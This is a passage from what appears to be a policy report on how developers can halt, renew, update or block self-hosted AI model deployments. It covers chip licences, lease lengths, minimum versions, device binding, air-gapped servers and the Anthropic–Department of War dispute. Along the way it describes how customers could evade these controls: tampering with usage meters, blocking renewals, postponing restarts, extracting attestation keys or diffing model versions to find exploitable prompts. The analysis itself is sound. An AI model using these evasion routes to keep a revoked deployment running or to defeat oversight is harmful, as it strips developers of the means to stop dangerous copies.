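### Licences that run out with use

A lease can also limit the amount of work instead of the time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses building such a limit into AI chips. Under this proposal, called offline licensing, a chip would need a licence that allowed it a set number of operations or memory transfers. Once the chip had used up its allowance, it would shut down or run at reduced capacity until its operator obtained another licence.

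The chip would need a meter, a licence to compare the meter's reading with, and a way to slow or stop itself. O'Gara and colleagues list energy use, running time, arithmetic operations and data moved to and from memory among the things a meter could measure. They also report co-author James Petrie's argument that clock cycles are the best single measure, because a chip can count them easily and they track the amount of computation fairly well.

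Most of the proposed protection is ordinary cryptography. The issuer signs each licence, and the chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that nobody can change, which prevents forgery. Each licence has a higher number than the last, and the chip rejects old numbers, so an operator can't reuse a licence. Each licence also includes the identifier of a single chip, so it won't work on another. Attacks on the hardware are harder to prevent. An operator could tamper with the meter, bypass the part that slows the chip down, or cut the power in the hope of interfering with either. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors, but O'Gara and colleagues describe research on hardware licences for AI as nascent.

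Because the allowance depends on use, it limits how much a misused copy can produce more tightly than how long it can run. If each licence covers what a chip can do in 24 hours at full speed and the issuer refuses the next one, a busy server runs out within a day. A server working at a quarter of its capacity runs for up to four days, and one that is switched off keeps its allowance for as long as it stays off. At the assumed speed of 5,000 tokens per second, each can produce no more than 432 million further tokens. This limit is useful against someone who wants the model to write thousands of attack programs, but much less so against someone who needs only one and is willing to wait for the right day to ask for it.

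Small allowances would make a refusal take effect sooner, but O'Gara and colleagues note that operators would then have to renew more often. The number of messages should not be a problem for the developer with two hundred customers. If each customer had one server with eight chips, and each chip needed a new licence every day, the issuer would sign 1,600 licences a day. O'Gara and colleagues are more concerned about schemes that cover hundreds of thousands of chips.

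Unlike any lease inside the model's software, chip licences would also work on unsealed weights. A customer with a readable copy can remove a timer from the software but can't easily remove a meter from the chip. However, the customer can move the weights to chips without a meter, including the chips now in service. A chip also can't easily distinguish a dangerous model from the manufacturer's fraud-detection system, so refusing a licence would stop both. The issuer would probably be a chip maker or a government, not the model's developer. O'Gara and colleagues leave open who should issue licences, but suggest that several parties could do it jointly.

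A developer could copy the idea in software without new hardware. The signed permission would state a token limit as well as an expiry date, and the sealed software would stop at whichever came first. The prototype for small devices in *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* already has a usage limit that only the model's owner can change.

O'Gara and colleagues also borrow a classification of attackers for judging how strong a renewal scheme has to be. The first group spends little and badly wants to avoid discovery, the second spends heavily but still tries to hide, and the third spends heavily and does not care about being noticed. A manufacturer that could lose its contract is probably in the first group, and a lease in sealed software should be enough to restrain it. A state that has seized the manufacturer's server room is in the third, and neither a software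 timer nor a chip meter has a proven record against such an attacker.

### What a short lease costs the customer

With a short lease, customers can lose the model during a network outage. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud region in northern Virginia disrupted online services around the world for about 15 hours. If a developer had run its only renewal server there, customers with a 30-minute limit would have lost the model within half an hour and gone without it for the rest of the outage. Customers with a 24-hour lease that renewed every 8 hours would have kept the model throughout, because each copy would have had at least 16 hours left when the outage began. In an 18-hour outage, a quarter of them would have lost the model before the end.

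| Arrangement | Delay after a silent refusal | Effect of a 15-hour outage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini heartbeat (30 minutes) | Up to about 30 minutes | Model down for about 14.5 hours |
| 24-hour lease, renewed every 8 hours | 16 to 24 hours | None |
| NVIDIA's example (24 hours, renewed every 4.8 hours) | 19.2 to 24 hours | None |
| 24-hour lease, renewed every 8 hours, with 3 days' grace | 88 to 96 hours | None |

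A failure at the developer's end is worse than one at the customer's, because it affects every customer at once. The developer can reduce this risk by running several renewal servers in different places and with different cloud companies, though extra servers don't help a customer whose own connection is down. NVIDIA supports clusters of up to nine of its on-premises licence servers, so that another can take over if the main one fails.

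Ordinary outages are also much more common than emergencies. If the manufacturer's connection fails for four hours twice a year, a 30-minute limit will stop the model for seven hours a year. If a dangerous flaw turns up once in ten years, the limit will shut the model down twenty times for outages and once for safety over that period. After the third or fourth outage, the manufacturer may well switch to an open-weight model, which no developer can shut down.

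A short limit also gives outsiders a way to turn the model off. Without touching a hospital's computers, an attacker who can cut its internet connection can stop a model that has a 30-minute heartbeat. A hospital that uses the model to help staff respond to cyberattacks would lose it during such an attack. The model would also stop if the developer closed down or lost its renewal system to a ransomware attack.

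For reasons like these, companies that sell software for factories tend to use long leases. Licences from a local server for one of GE's industrial products last between 7 and 54 days, with 21 as the default, according to GE's *Modifying Lease Expiry Period*. Google lets other programs on its connected machines run for up to seven days without contact, more than three hundred times as long as it allows Gemini. Long leases also have a small drawback for customers. NVIDIA (2025) warns that when virtual machines crash instead of shutting down properly, the server can count their licences as in use for seven days and run out of licences for new machines. It advises customers with this problem to shorten the lease.

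Longer leases and grace periods mostly help honest customers, but they give a dishonest one the same extra time. Someone at the manufacturer who wants to misuse the model can disconnect the server. With a 24-hour lease and three days' grace, that allows up to 96 hours of use that the developer can't interrupt remotely, or about 1.7 billion tokens at the assumed speed. Whether that is acceptable depends on the model. A week's grace seems reasonable for a model that could at worst leak the customer's own documents. For one that can write working attack code against industrial control systems, more than a few hours seems hard to justify, and a customer that needs longer may be better served by a less capable model.

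During the grace period, the software could alert the administrators, limit each user to a few requests an hour, or refuse requests for code while still answering questions about the manufacturer's own documents. These limits would resemble NVIDIA's gradual slowdown, but they would apply from the first minute and a restart would not reset them. An hourly limit would sharply cut total output, but it has the same weakness as throttling.

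The developer can also change the length of the lease. Each permission has its own expiry time, so the developer could issue seven-day permissions in normal times and one-hour permissions after the first credible report of a flaw. If the software requested renewal every 8 hours and replaced the old permission with whatever it received, every connected copy would be on a one-hour lease within 8 hours, and would request renewal more often from then on. Customers could keep working while the developer investigated, and a later refusal would take effect within an hour. A customer that noticed the change could block the renewals and keep its old permission for up to seven days. But a deployment that stopped requesting renewal just after the developer shortened its leases would stand out, and the developer could telephone the customer or send someone to the site.

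## Withholding updates

Refusing to renew a lease stops the installed model, while withholding updates leaves it running.

### What an update can contain

An update may replace the model itself or any of the software and data that surround it.

| Part | What it does | What the customer lacks without a new version | When this starts to matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Make up the model | Improvements; the old abilities stay | After months, as competitors move to newer models |
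| Safety filters | Check requests and answers, and block dangerous ones | Protection against newly discovered tricks | The day a trick becomes known |
| Serving software | Loads the weights and queues requests | Bug fixes, and compatibility with newer systems | After about a year, on Google's support schedule |
| Security patches | Close flaws in the operating system and the chips' built-in software | Protection against intruders | Hours to weeks after a flaw becomes public |
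| Lists of trusted versions | Tell whoever checks an attestation which versions are safe | The means to spot a machine with a newly found flaw | As soon as someone can exploit the flaw |

Customers can go without new weights for a long time and fall a generation behind, even when no one is withholding updates. In April 2026 Sambi announced the latest Gemini Flash models for connected customers, as a preview on servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The certified Dell server has older chips, and in July it still ran only Gemini 2.5 Flash.

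Google Cloud's *Support for Distributed Cloud connected* promises a new release of the platform underneath Gemini every four months and at least 12 months of support for each one. Google aims to fix flaws it rates high-severity within 30 days, moderate ones within 90 and low ones within 180. After support ends, Google helps only with moving to a newer release.

### The installed model keeps its abilities

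If the developer discovers that its model can write attack code and withholds updates from the chemical manufacturer, the manufacturer's copy can still write that code because its weights haven't changed. The copy does become outdated, since its training doesn't cover industrial controllers released later, but a user can paste in the manual.

Withholding updates puts commercial pressure on the manufacturer, but it works slowly. On Google's schedule, a customer that had just installed the newest release would miss its first one after four months and lose support after a year. That would matter to a company that planned to rely on the model for years, but not to an employee who wanted a working attack program this week.

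Withholding all updates can also increase the danger. The safety filter would stay as it was, so tricks that attackers found later would work on this copy. An unpatched server is easier to break into, and an intruder could then use the model. An unpatched processor flaw could let someone read the weights out of protected memory. To pressure a customer, a developer would do better to withhold new models and features but keep sending filter updates and security patches.

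Google's support policy allows a shutdown in one situation. If a customer runs an unsupported release and Google finds a critical vulnerability that it believes threatens its own or the customer's infrastructure, Google may "disable, disconnect, shut down, or force-update" the deployment. The policy covers customers' own hardware as well as Google's, so it presumably applies to machines that run Gemini. This is the closest Google's documentation comes to describing a remote shutdown by Google, but it concerns security holes in old platform software and would not obviously cover a supported deployment whose model turned out to be dangerous.

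### Sending a correction

The developer can instead deliver an update that removes the danger. The quickest option is a patched filter, which the developer could train to recognise the dangerous phrasing, test, and send over a slow connection in minutes because the file is small. But the filter may block only that phrasing, and an attacker can look for another. It also has to run inside the sealed environment, because an administrator could remove it if it ran outside.

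Retraining the model so that it refuses to write attack code, or no longer can, changes the model itself and takes longer. The new weights are also much bigger than a filter. If they were 500 gigabytes, downloading them over the 1-gigabit line that Google requires would take a little over an hour.

The developer could also send an earlier version of the model, which has already been tested. This helps only if the earlier version lacks the dangerous ability. Update software often rejects old version numbers to stop anyone reinstalling a release with known flaws, so the developer would have to reissue the old weights under a new number.

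With most self-hosted software, the customer's administrator decides whether to install an update, but customers of Google's connected platform mostly decide only when to install it. Google Cloud says updates are mandatory, though customers can choose daily or weekly maintenance windows of at least five hours. Google starts updating 48 hours after it announces a release. A full round of updates can take 15 hours, so with one five-hour window a week, it would finish two weeks after it started. Google reserves the right to install emergency upgrades outside these windows, and says an urgent fix typically takes three days to qualify for release. Services that run on the platform have their own update rules.

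Customers have good reasons to delay updates. A Gemini deployment is a single machine, so any update that restarts it presumably takes the model offline. Upgrades can also fail, and Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud connected release notes* list a fix, in version 1.11.1, for bugs that caused this on single-machine clusters. A manufacturer that has tested the model's answers for quality control would have to retest them, because a retrained model answers differently. It might also suspect that the "safer" model is simply a cheaper one. An employee who is misusing the model will want to keep the old version.

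Operators of Google's air-gapped product install each release themselves. Google Cloud's *Software support and deprecation policy* gives them 60 days to install a new feature or minor version, with a final limit of 120 days.

### Minimum versions

A developer can stop customers from staying on an old version by setting a minimum version on its server. Whenever a deployment attests in order to obtain its key or renew its lease, the server refuses it if its version is older than the minimum. To force customers off version 7, for example, the developer releases version 8 and raises the minimum to 8.

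If the deployment checks the minimum version only when it starts, version 7 keeps running until the next restart. With the 24-hour lease renewed every 8 hours, every copy still on version 7 stops 16 to 24 hours after the developer raises the minimum. A customer that installs version 8 before then loses access to the model only during the installation. A minimum is therefore easier to impose than an outright refusal to renew, which stops customers whether or not they update. If the developer has no safe version to offer, raising the minimum has the same effect as refusing renewal.

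The rule needs everything a lease needs, plus an attestation that identifies the version and permissions that each name the version they cover. Otherwise a customer could renew with version 8 and then start version 7 from a backup. Customers also need time to catch up. On Google's platform, a customer several releases behind has to install each release in turn, which can take more than 15 hours.

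Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images* describes a working rule of this kind for a service that runs sealed workloads on Google's cloud. Google labels each version of the service's operating system LATEST for about a month and STABLE for about six months. A company that supplies data to a workload can require one of these labels before releasing the data. Google can remove the STABLE label early, for instance after the discovery of a critical vulnerability, and from 1 April 2027 it will remove the label automatically when the six months end.

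Google advises against requiring LATEST for long-running workloads, because if a new version comes out while a workload is running, the workload will fail attestation the next time its token is due for renewal. A workload can keep using a key it already has, so a developer that wanted to use these labels for revocation would have to make the model depend on a fresh token.

Policy writers can also leave out the check for a label such as STABLE. In a security audit of Google's system, NCC Group (2025) warned that this could give AWS resources to a workload running on a debug image, a test version whose operator has full access to the machine.

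Default settings can delay enforcement of a new minimum version by a year. On 10 February 2026, Intel disclosed flaws in the module that isolates confidential virtual machines on several of its processors, including the fifth-generation Xeons, the family used in Google's certified server. The fix is a new version of the module, which some machines must restart to install. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, anyone who checks attestations can request the updated list of trusted versions immediately, but Intel won't supply it by default until 10 February 2027. Until then, a developer that uses the default would keep releasing keys to unpatched machines. Fortanix, which sells confidential-computing software, also advises checking that the list is recent enough, because machines running outdated versions can pass a check against an old list.

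Intel eventually applies a minimum to the hardware too. According to Intel, once it has stopped servicing a processor, that processor can no longer get a positive attestation result after the next round of fixes for other chips. A customer whose developer requires a positive result would then have to buy a new server.

### How fast organisations install urgent fixes

If customers decide when to update, the best available evidence of how quickly they will comes from ordinary security patches. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers already exploit, and patches for these are among the most urgent. According to the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly study by the American telecoms company Verizon, organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median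 time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop puts the sample at more than 13,000 organisations.

The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with data on individual cases, each of them one flaw on one machine. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35 per cent of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 per cent in 2024, and that about 9 per cent had no prospect of being closed in the near term. Qualys gives a median of nine days from detecting a case to closing it. Verizon's median is much longer, at 43 days, probably because Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only when an organisation has dealt with it everywhere. The longer figure is more relevant to a dangerous model, since a single remaining copy can still write attack code.

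If the two hundred customers updated their models at the pace seen in the Qualys data, 70 would still be running the dangerous version after four weeks, and about 18 would have no plan to replace it soon.

The comparison is rough because CISA's catalogue includes flaws in phones and web browsers as well as servers, and Qualys counts from when CISA lists a flaw, which may be long after a patch came out. The organisations also had many flaws to patch at once, and the median number was 50% higher than the year before. Alex Pinto, the lead author of Verizon's report, said that patching faster was now "impossible" at these volumes, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. A customer with one expensive AI server and direct contact with the developer should be able to patch faster. But a security patch protects the company that installs it, while a correction to the manufacturer's model may mainly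 protect someone else, such as a water utility in another country.

Publishing a correction can also help attackers. AI has cut the time they need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), whose data predates the newest models. Someone with access to both the old and new versions of a model could send each the same requests, find those that only the old version answers, and use them on any copy still running the old version.

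### What a push channel can do

When the vendor installs updates itself, they can spread in minutes. CrowdStrike's security software runs on customers' computers, and the company frequently sends it files describing new kinds of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that made Windows computers crash. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million devices, according to a Microsoft figure in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

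Customers could not have avoided the faulty file by choosing to delay updates. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that they could keep the main program one or two versions behind, but this setting did not apply to the files about new attacks. A bug in the company's checking software led it to approve the file. Recovery took much longer than the damage. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were back online by the evening of 29 July.

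A developer with a channel like this could probably reach two hundred connected deployments within minutes. But someone misusing a model might block the connection, whereas nobody was trying to keep CrowdStrike's file out. Computers that were offline during those 78 minutes didn't receive the file, and an air-gapped model wouldn't receive an update either. CrowdStrike's file was a small piece of configuration data, which can be sent much faster than new weights. The crashes stopped everything on the affected machines, including programs that hospitals and airlines depended on, but customers could restore the machines. A customer could restore a dangerous model in the same way, unless a minimum-version rule prevented the old version from getting its key.

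After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to send such files to a small group of machines first and to give customers more say over when they arrive. Both changes would slow an emergency correction. If a developer sent a patched filter to two customers, to twenty more an hour later, and to the rest an hour after that, most customers would get it two hours late. The delay seems acceptable to avoid breaking two hundred installations at once, at least if the developer shortens the leases while it waits.

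## Blocking new installations

Blocking new installations also leaves existing copies running, but it prevents their number from growing. If the developer of the model that writes attack code has supplied two hundred customers and has orders from fifty more, a block keeps the total at two hundred customers. The developer can refuse an installation at any step between the order and the model's first answer.

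### The gates in Google's procedure

The customer buys the server from Dell, so Google can first refuse when the customer orders the Gemini software through a Google sales representative. In July 2026 Google Cloud offered the software in 15 countries, ten of them in Europe.

The customer then registers the machine by giving Google Cloud the service tag that identifies each Dell server, the identifiers of the data drives, the block of network addresses the machine will use, and the Google Cloud project that will host it. Google therefore knows which machine will run the model and on whose account. The customer also has to get a validation program from its Google representative and run it. The program inspects the server for up to 15 minutes and produces a report, which the customer sends back. Google could withhold the program or reject the report.

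The customer can schedule the technician only after that. The technician installs the Gemini software in place of the temporary operating system used for the validation. This is probably the only time anyone from Google visits the building. A Google representative also helps create the cluster, the group of software services on which the model runs. The model file comes over the customer's connection to Google, and the confidential virtual machines have to pass attestation. Google Cloud does not describe how the key to Gemini's weights reaches the machine, but it presumably arrives after a successful attestation, as in the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

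| Gate | Who can refuse | How a refused buyer might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Google's sales staff | Order through another company |
| Registration | Google | Acquire a machine that Google has already registered |
| Technician's visit | Google | Acquire a machine that a technician has already set up |
| Download | Google | Copy the encrypted file from an existing customer |
| Attestation | Google, or Intel by withdrawing its service | Extract the signing key from a genuine chip |
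| First key release | Whoever runs the key server | Break into the key server |

Blocking a later step in the installation process stops more of the installations already on order. Suppose that, of 50 customers with orders, 30 are waiting for hardware, 15 are waiting for a technician, and 5 have the software installed but no key. If the developer only tells its sales staff to stop taking orders, all 50 installations go ahead. Cancelling the technicians' visits stops 45 of them, and refusing to release keys stops all 50. In an emergency, the developer should therefore close the key server to new machines first, then tell the sales staff to stop taking orders.

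Other developers can use similar gates. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says Dell and SpaceXAI use its technology to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises. In NVIDIA's reference design, the model's provider encrypts the weights and sets the conditions for releasing the key. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the software supplier and the operator of the machines register the fingerprints of an approved installation, and a workload gets the key only if it matches them. The operating instructions in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* include a procedure for disabling key release in an emergency, which comes close to a documented way to block new installations.

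Who can block a new installation depends on where the key server is. NVIDIA has the provider load its keys, and the conditions for releasing them, into a key manager on the customer's premises. The provider can refuse to load keys at a new site, but a site that already has them may be able to start a second copy on another approved machine. To prevent that, the conditions would have to name each machine, or the provider would have to keep remote control of the key manager.

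### Unsealed weights pass no gate

A customer with a readable copy of the weights can install the model on another machine without asking anyone. In January 2024, a model called miqu-1-70b appeared on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed on 31 January that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it, in a post reproduced by TechBriefly (2024). VentureBeat quotes him as saying that Mistral had trained the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

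The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify the source of a leak but doesn't stop anyone from running the file. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, Mistral seemed to have no plans to get the model taken down. Refusing every later order for the model would not have affected anyone who had already downloaded the file.

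Developers that publish a model's weights accept beforehand that they cannot revoke access to it. OpenAI warns in the model card for its open gpt-oss models that after release it cannot add protections or revoke access, even if attackers retrain the models to do harm.

### When a restart counts as a new installation

A server that keeps the weights key only in memory has to request the key again after every restart, and the request may look like one from a new installation. If the developer no longer releases keys to anyone, it will refuse the request, so a block on new installations will gradually shut down existing ones as they restart.

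Suppose a developer has 1,000 such servers in service and each restarts on average every 60 days, at random moments. The 60 days is an assumption, since operators' real restart rates could be quite different. On any day, about one in sixty of the servers still running restarts and fails to get its key. If N₀ is the number of servers at the start and T the average time between restarts, the number still running after *t* days is

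N(t) = N₀ × e^(−t/T)

Of the 1,000 servers, about 607 are still running after 30 days (1,000 × e^(−30/60)), and half have stopped after about 42 days (60 × ln 2). About 17 stop on the first day but only about ten on the thirtieth, because fewer are left to restart. The last one stops after about 450 days on average.

The result depends heavily on when and how often servers restart. If every server restarts exactly every 60 days, with the dates spread evenly, 500 are left after 30 days and none after 60. If customers learn of the block and restart only every 180 days on average, still at random, 846 are left after 30 days and the half-life rises to about 125 days.

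| Days after the block | Random, every 60 days on average | Fixed, every 60 days | Random, every 180 days on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 983 | 983 | 994 |
| 7 | 890 | 883 | 962 |
| 30 | 607 | 500 | 846 |
| 90 | 223 | 0 | 607 |
| 180 | 50 | 0 | 368 |

Customers also differ in how often their servers restart. If half the servers restart every 20 days on average and the other half every 100, the average interval is still 60 days, but only 482 servers are still running after 30 days and 83 after 180. The unreliable servers stop early, and the well-run ones last longer than the simple formula predicts. Anyone who deliberately keeps a dangerous copy running will be among the last to restart, so the average is a poor guide to how long that copy will run.

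If Google also stopped answering the heartbeat from its connected servers, a copy there would stop running far sooner than it would through this decay. The decay matters mainly for sealed deployments that check with the developer only when they start.

### Postponing a restart

A customer can postpone restarts by connecting the server to batteries and a generator, putting off patches that need a restart, and leaving working hardware alone. The server that Google certifies is already built to avoid interruptions. Google Cloud's parts list includes six power supplies, three of them spare, which staff can replace while the machine is running, and two system drives that hold the same data. The customer can also keep the model on one machine, since a new machine would have to pass attestation and get the key again. NVIDIA lists rescheduling, in which the cluster moves a workload to another machine,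 among the events that operators must plan for in the version of its design for containers, a common way of packaging software.

Customers cannot prevent every restart, since a hardware fault can crash the machine. NVIDIA's graphics chips also have a setting, called the ready state, that records whether the chip has passed attestation. NVIDIA warns that if someone switches it off afterwards, the driver no longer loads and the whole virtual machine must be reset. On Google's connected platform, updates are mandatory and some of them presumably restart the server, so a customer could not avoid a restart for long. A developer with that kind of access can refuse keys and then install an update that forces a restart.

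The developer also has to decide whether to warn customers that the model will not run again after their next restart. A customer that is warned and wants to keep the model will avoid restarting. Without a warning, a hospital that restarts its server for a routine patch will lose the model unexpectedly and may have no replacement ready. Warning customers seems right when the danger comes from outsiders and the customers are likely to cooperate. Silence is easier to defend if the developer suspects one of the customers.

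Depending on the developer at every restart can also cause outages in normal times. If the manufacturer loses power while the developer's key server is down, the model stays off until the server is back, even though nobody has refused to let it run.

### Binding the weights to one machine

A developer may want to block new copies while still letting existing customers restart their machines after a power cut. To do this, the key server must distinguish between a registered machine that is restarting and a machine it has never given a key. An attestation showing only that the hardware is genuine and the software is approved is not enough, because a second machine of the same type would also pass.

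Device binding ties the weights to one machine. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes a form of it for office and home computers. Its key exchange resembles the key release that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, but the developer's licence server encrypts the weights key for the security hardware of one registered device and sends it in a licence token. The device then loads the weights without writing the decrypted version to disk.

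Someone who copies the encrypted weights to another computer cannot decrypt them there. Copying the token also fails, because the token contains the original hardware's identifier and the second computer lacks the private key needed to decrypt the token.

Binding makes a block more precise. The developer can freeze its list at two hundred machines, let each of them restart, and refuse the two hundred and first, even if its owner has a complete copy of the encrypted file. But binding can also mean that existing installations no longer stop gradually as they restart. Vinjam and Narukulla describe no expiry date and no way to revoke a token, and they count it as an advantage that an outage at the vendor doesn't affect the customer's model. If the token stays on the device, a registered machine can presumably restart without the developer's approval for as long as the hardware lasts. A developer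 that wants to block new machines precisely and still stop existing ones over time would have to keep the list on its own server and make each machine check it at every start.

The proposal leaves open how to handle repairs. If a technician replaces the part that holds the private key, the licence server will treat the manufacturer's server as a new machine. During a block, the developer would have to decide whether to register it again. If the developer refuses, hardware failures would gradually reduce the number of copies, though probably much more slowly than restarts would.

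A refused buyer could also purchase a registered server from an existing customer, and the hardware would attest as before. The buyer may not even need the server. Google Cloud lets administrators create access keys for a Gemini endpoint that last up to 366 days, and a customer could give one to another company that can reach its network. Google's preview terms forbid customers to disclose the model's output to third parties, but this is only a contractual restriction. Blocking new installations therefore limits the number of machines, but each machine can serve many people.

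Device binding for AI models is largely untested. Vinjam and Narukulla, both independent researchers, report no trial of their scheme and no attempt to break it. They would let a Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip found in most business computers, hold the key. The chip can keep the key from leaving the machine, but it does not encrypt main memory, so an administrator could defeat the binding by copying the decrypted weights from there. *LoREnc* (2026), another proposal for protecting weights on users' devices, assumes that attackers can inspect the memory of devices they control. It also relies on protected hardware to hold its keys, and it does not analyze physical attacks or leaked keys.

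A leaked device key would let an attacker pass off any number of computers as the registered one. If every start goes through the developer's server, the developer might notice requests for the same machine's key coming from two places at once. If the token stays on the device, the developer would notice nothing.

Weights can also be tied to the chip itself. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips that derive a fingerprint from tiny physical differences in their silicon, so that the weights work on only one chip. It also describes chips from the company Taalas that have a single model built permanently into their circuits. A developer could set the exact number of these copies by limiting how many chips it orders. But the chips would need no key, so their owner could restart them freely, and the developer could not correct the model inside them.

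### When a block matters most

A block is most useful early in a rollout. Suppose the developer supplies five customers a week and plans to reach 200 in 40 weeks. If the engineer finds the dangerous phrasing in week 6, 30 copies are running and a block prevents the other 170. If the engineer finds it in week 38, a block prevents only ten. A slower rollout gives the developer more time to find flaws while few copies exist, so it has some safety value even if the developer never uses a block.

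Blocking new installations also works against a particular buyer whom the developer has not yet supplied. If the sales staff discover that a company ordering the model is a front for a criminal group, they can cancel the order, and the group gets no copy of its own. Google's gates give its staff several chances to notice problems, such as an address that doesn't match the company or a room that doesn't look like a manufacturer's. If the group already has a running server, refusing its next order only stops it from getting a second one.

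A block on new installations does not affect the manufacturer's copy until the server restarts, and one server is enough to write attack code. But a block is easy to impose and lift. It delays waiting buyers, and no working system fails as long as registered machines can still restart. The developer can therefore block new installations on the first plausible report of a flaw, while it decides whether the evidence justifies stopping two hundred customers' systems.

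## Air-gapped and classified deployments

An air-gapped machine has no outside network link, so the developer can't send it a command or notice when it stops responding. Suppose one of the two hundred customers is a navy that runs the model on an air-gapped server at a shore base. When the engineer finds the dangerous phrasing, the developer has fewer options for the navy's copy than for the chemical manufacturer's.

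### The four powers without a link

To halt the model, the developer has to telephone the navy and ask. An officer can shut it down in minutes, but the developer's own staff would need permission to enter the base. Some isolated networks take in data through a data diode, a device that lets traffic pass in one direction only. A signed stop command could reach the server that way if the navy agreed to forward it, but the signed proof that the model had stopped couldn't come back. Someone would have to carry the proof out on a disk.

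Refusing renewal still works if the developer built in a lease at delivery, but people have to carry the messages. The server writes its attestation and a random number to a disk, and an officer takes the disk to a connected computer. The developer signs a new permission, and the officer carries it back. Each renewal requires a trip, so the navy will want long permissions. If permissions last 90 days and an officer makes the trip every 30, a copy stops 60 to 90 days after the developer starts refusing. One-day permissions would stop it much sooner but would require a trip every day.

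The developer can still withhold updates by no longer supplying them, but sending a correction is harder. On Google's schedule for air-gapped operators, a patched filter that could reach a connected customer in minutes might take months to arrive.

The developer can still refuse to supply a second server or a second key. But if the navy's key isn't tied to one machine, the navy can start another copy on any approved machine it owns, and the developer won't see the request.

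| Power | Without a network link | What it then depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Halting running inference | Becomes a request | The customer's consent |
| Refusing key renewal | Survives, but takes weeks or months | A lease built in at delivery |
| Withholding updates | Survives | Nothing |
| Blocking new installations | Survives for machines that need a key from outside | Keys that work on one machine only |

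### Claude at the US Department of War

The best evidence of what a developer can do to a model on military systems comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense. For most deployments, the public has only the vendor's description. In this case, Anthropic executives described the company's access under oath, and the government had both a strong motive and the opportunity to contradict them.

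US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since November 2024 through a partnership with the data-analysis company Palantir, according to *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, a repost of an early order in the case. Since March 2025 the Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Because cloud companies were also involved, the Department did not always own the machines. The arrangement was closer to AWS's AI Factories than to the navy's server, because Anthropic supplied the model and someone else ran it. A classified network links many machines to each other while keeping them off the public internet, so whoever administers it can still reach the model.

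The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Department asked Anthropic for contract terms allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Department to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems.

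### What the government feared

Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behaviour, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain backdoors (hidden ways for the company to get in).

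The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records two incidents that Michael cited. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. He also said that, in a conversation with a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later confirmed to the Department that the company did not object to that use, and Michael did not point to anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

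A military commander has reason to worry about a supplier that expects a phone call before it grants an exception, but a contract that requires permission doesn't technically prevent the commander from running the model without it. If the Department had ignored the red lines, Anthropic could have sued or ended the contract. The memorandum claimed that Anthropic could also have switched the model off.

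### What Anthropic said it could do

Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. Ramasamy stated that Anthropic's only role was to provide the model to the Department or its main contractor. Once a model is deployed, Anthropic can't "access, alter, or shut down" it or see the Department's prompts. A deployed model doesn't change or deteriorate by itself.

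Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the tool can't intervene or affect the model's behaviour. The commercial version of Claude has real-time safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department was a contractual limit that the company had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic also couldn't directly see how the Department used the model.

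According to the declarations, Anthropic can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a complete replacement. Cloud providers and the Department then run security tests and independent evaluations of the new model, giving it prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and humans. Anthropic only responds to feedback and requests, and the Department decides whether to deploy the new model.

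This procedure protects the Department from unwelcome changes but also delays improvements. If Anthropic found that Claude Gov would write attack code for anyone who used a certain phrase, it would have to train a replacement and wait for the Department to test and approve it. The old model would keep running in the meantime unless the Department or a partner switched it off.

The declarations also make it very unlikely that Claude Gov runs on a lease. With a lease, Anthropic could shut the model down by declining to renew a key, and Ramasamy swore that it couldn't shut the model down. Anthropic could still withhold future models and could presumably refuse to supply a new partner, but the order does not discuss whether it could prevent an existing partner from starting more copies.

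### The government's retreat

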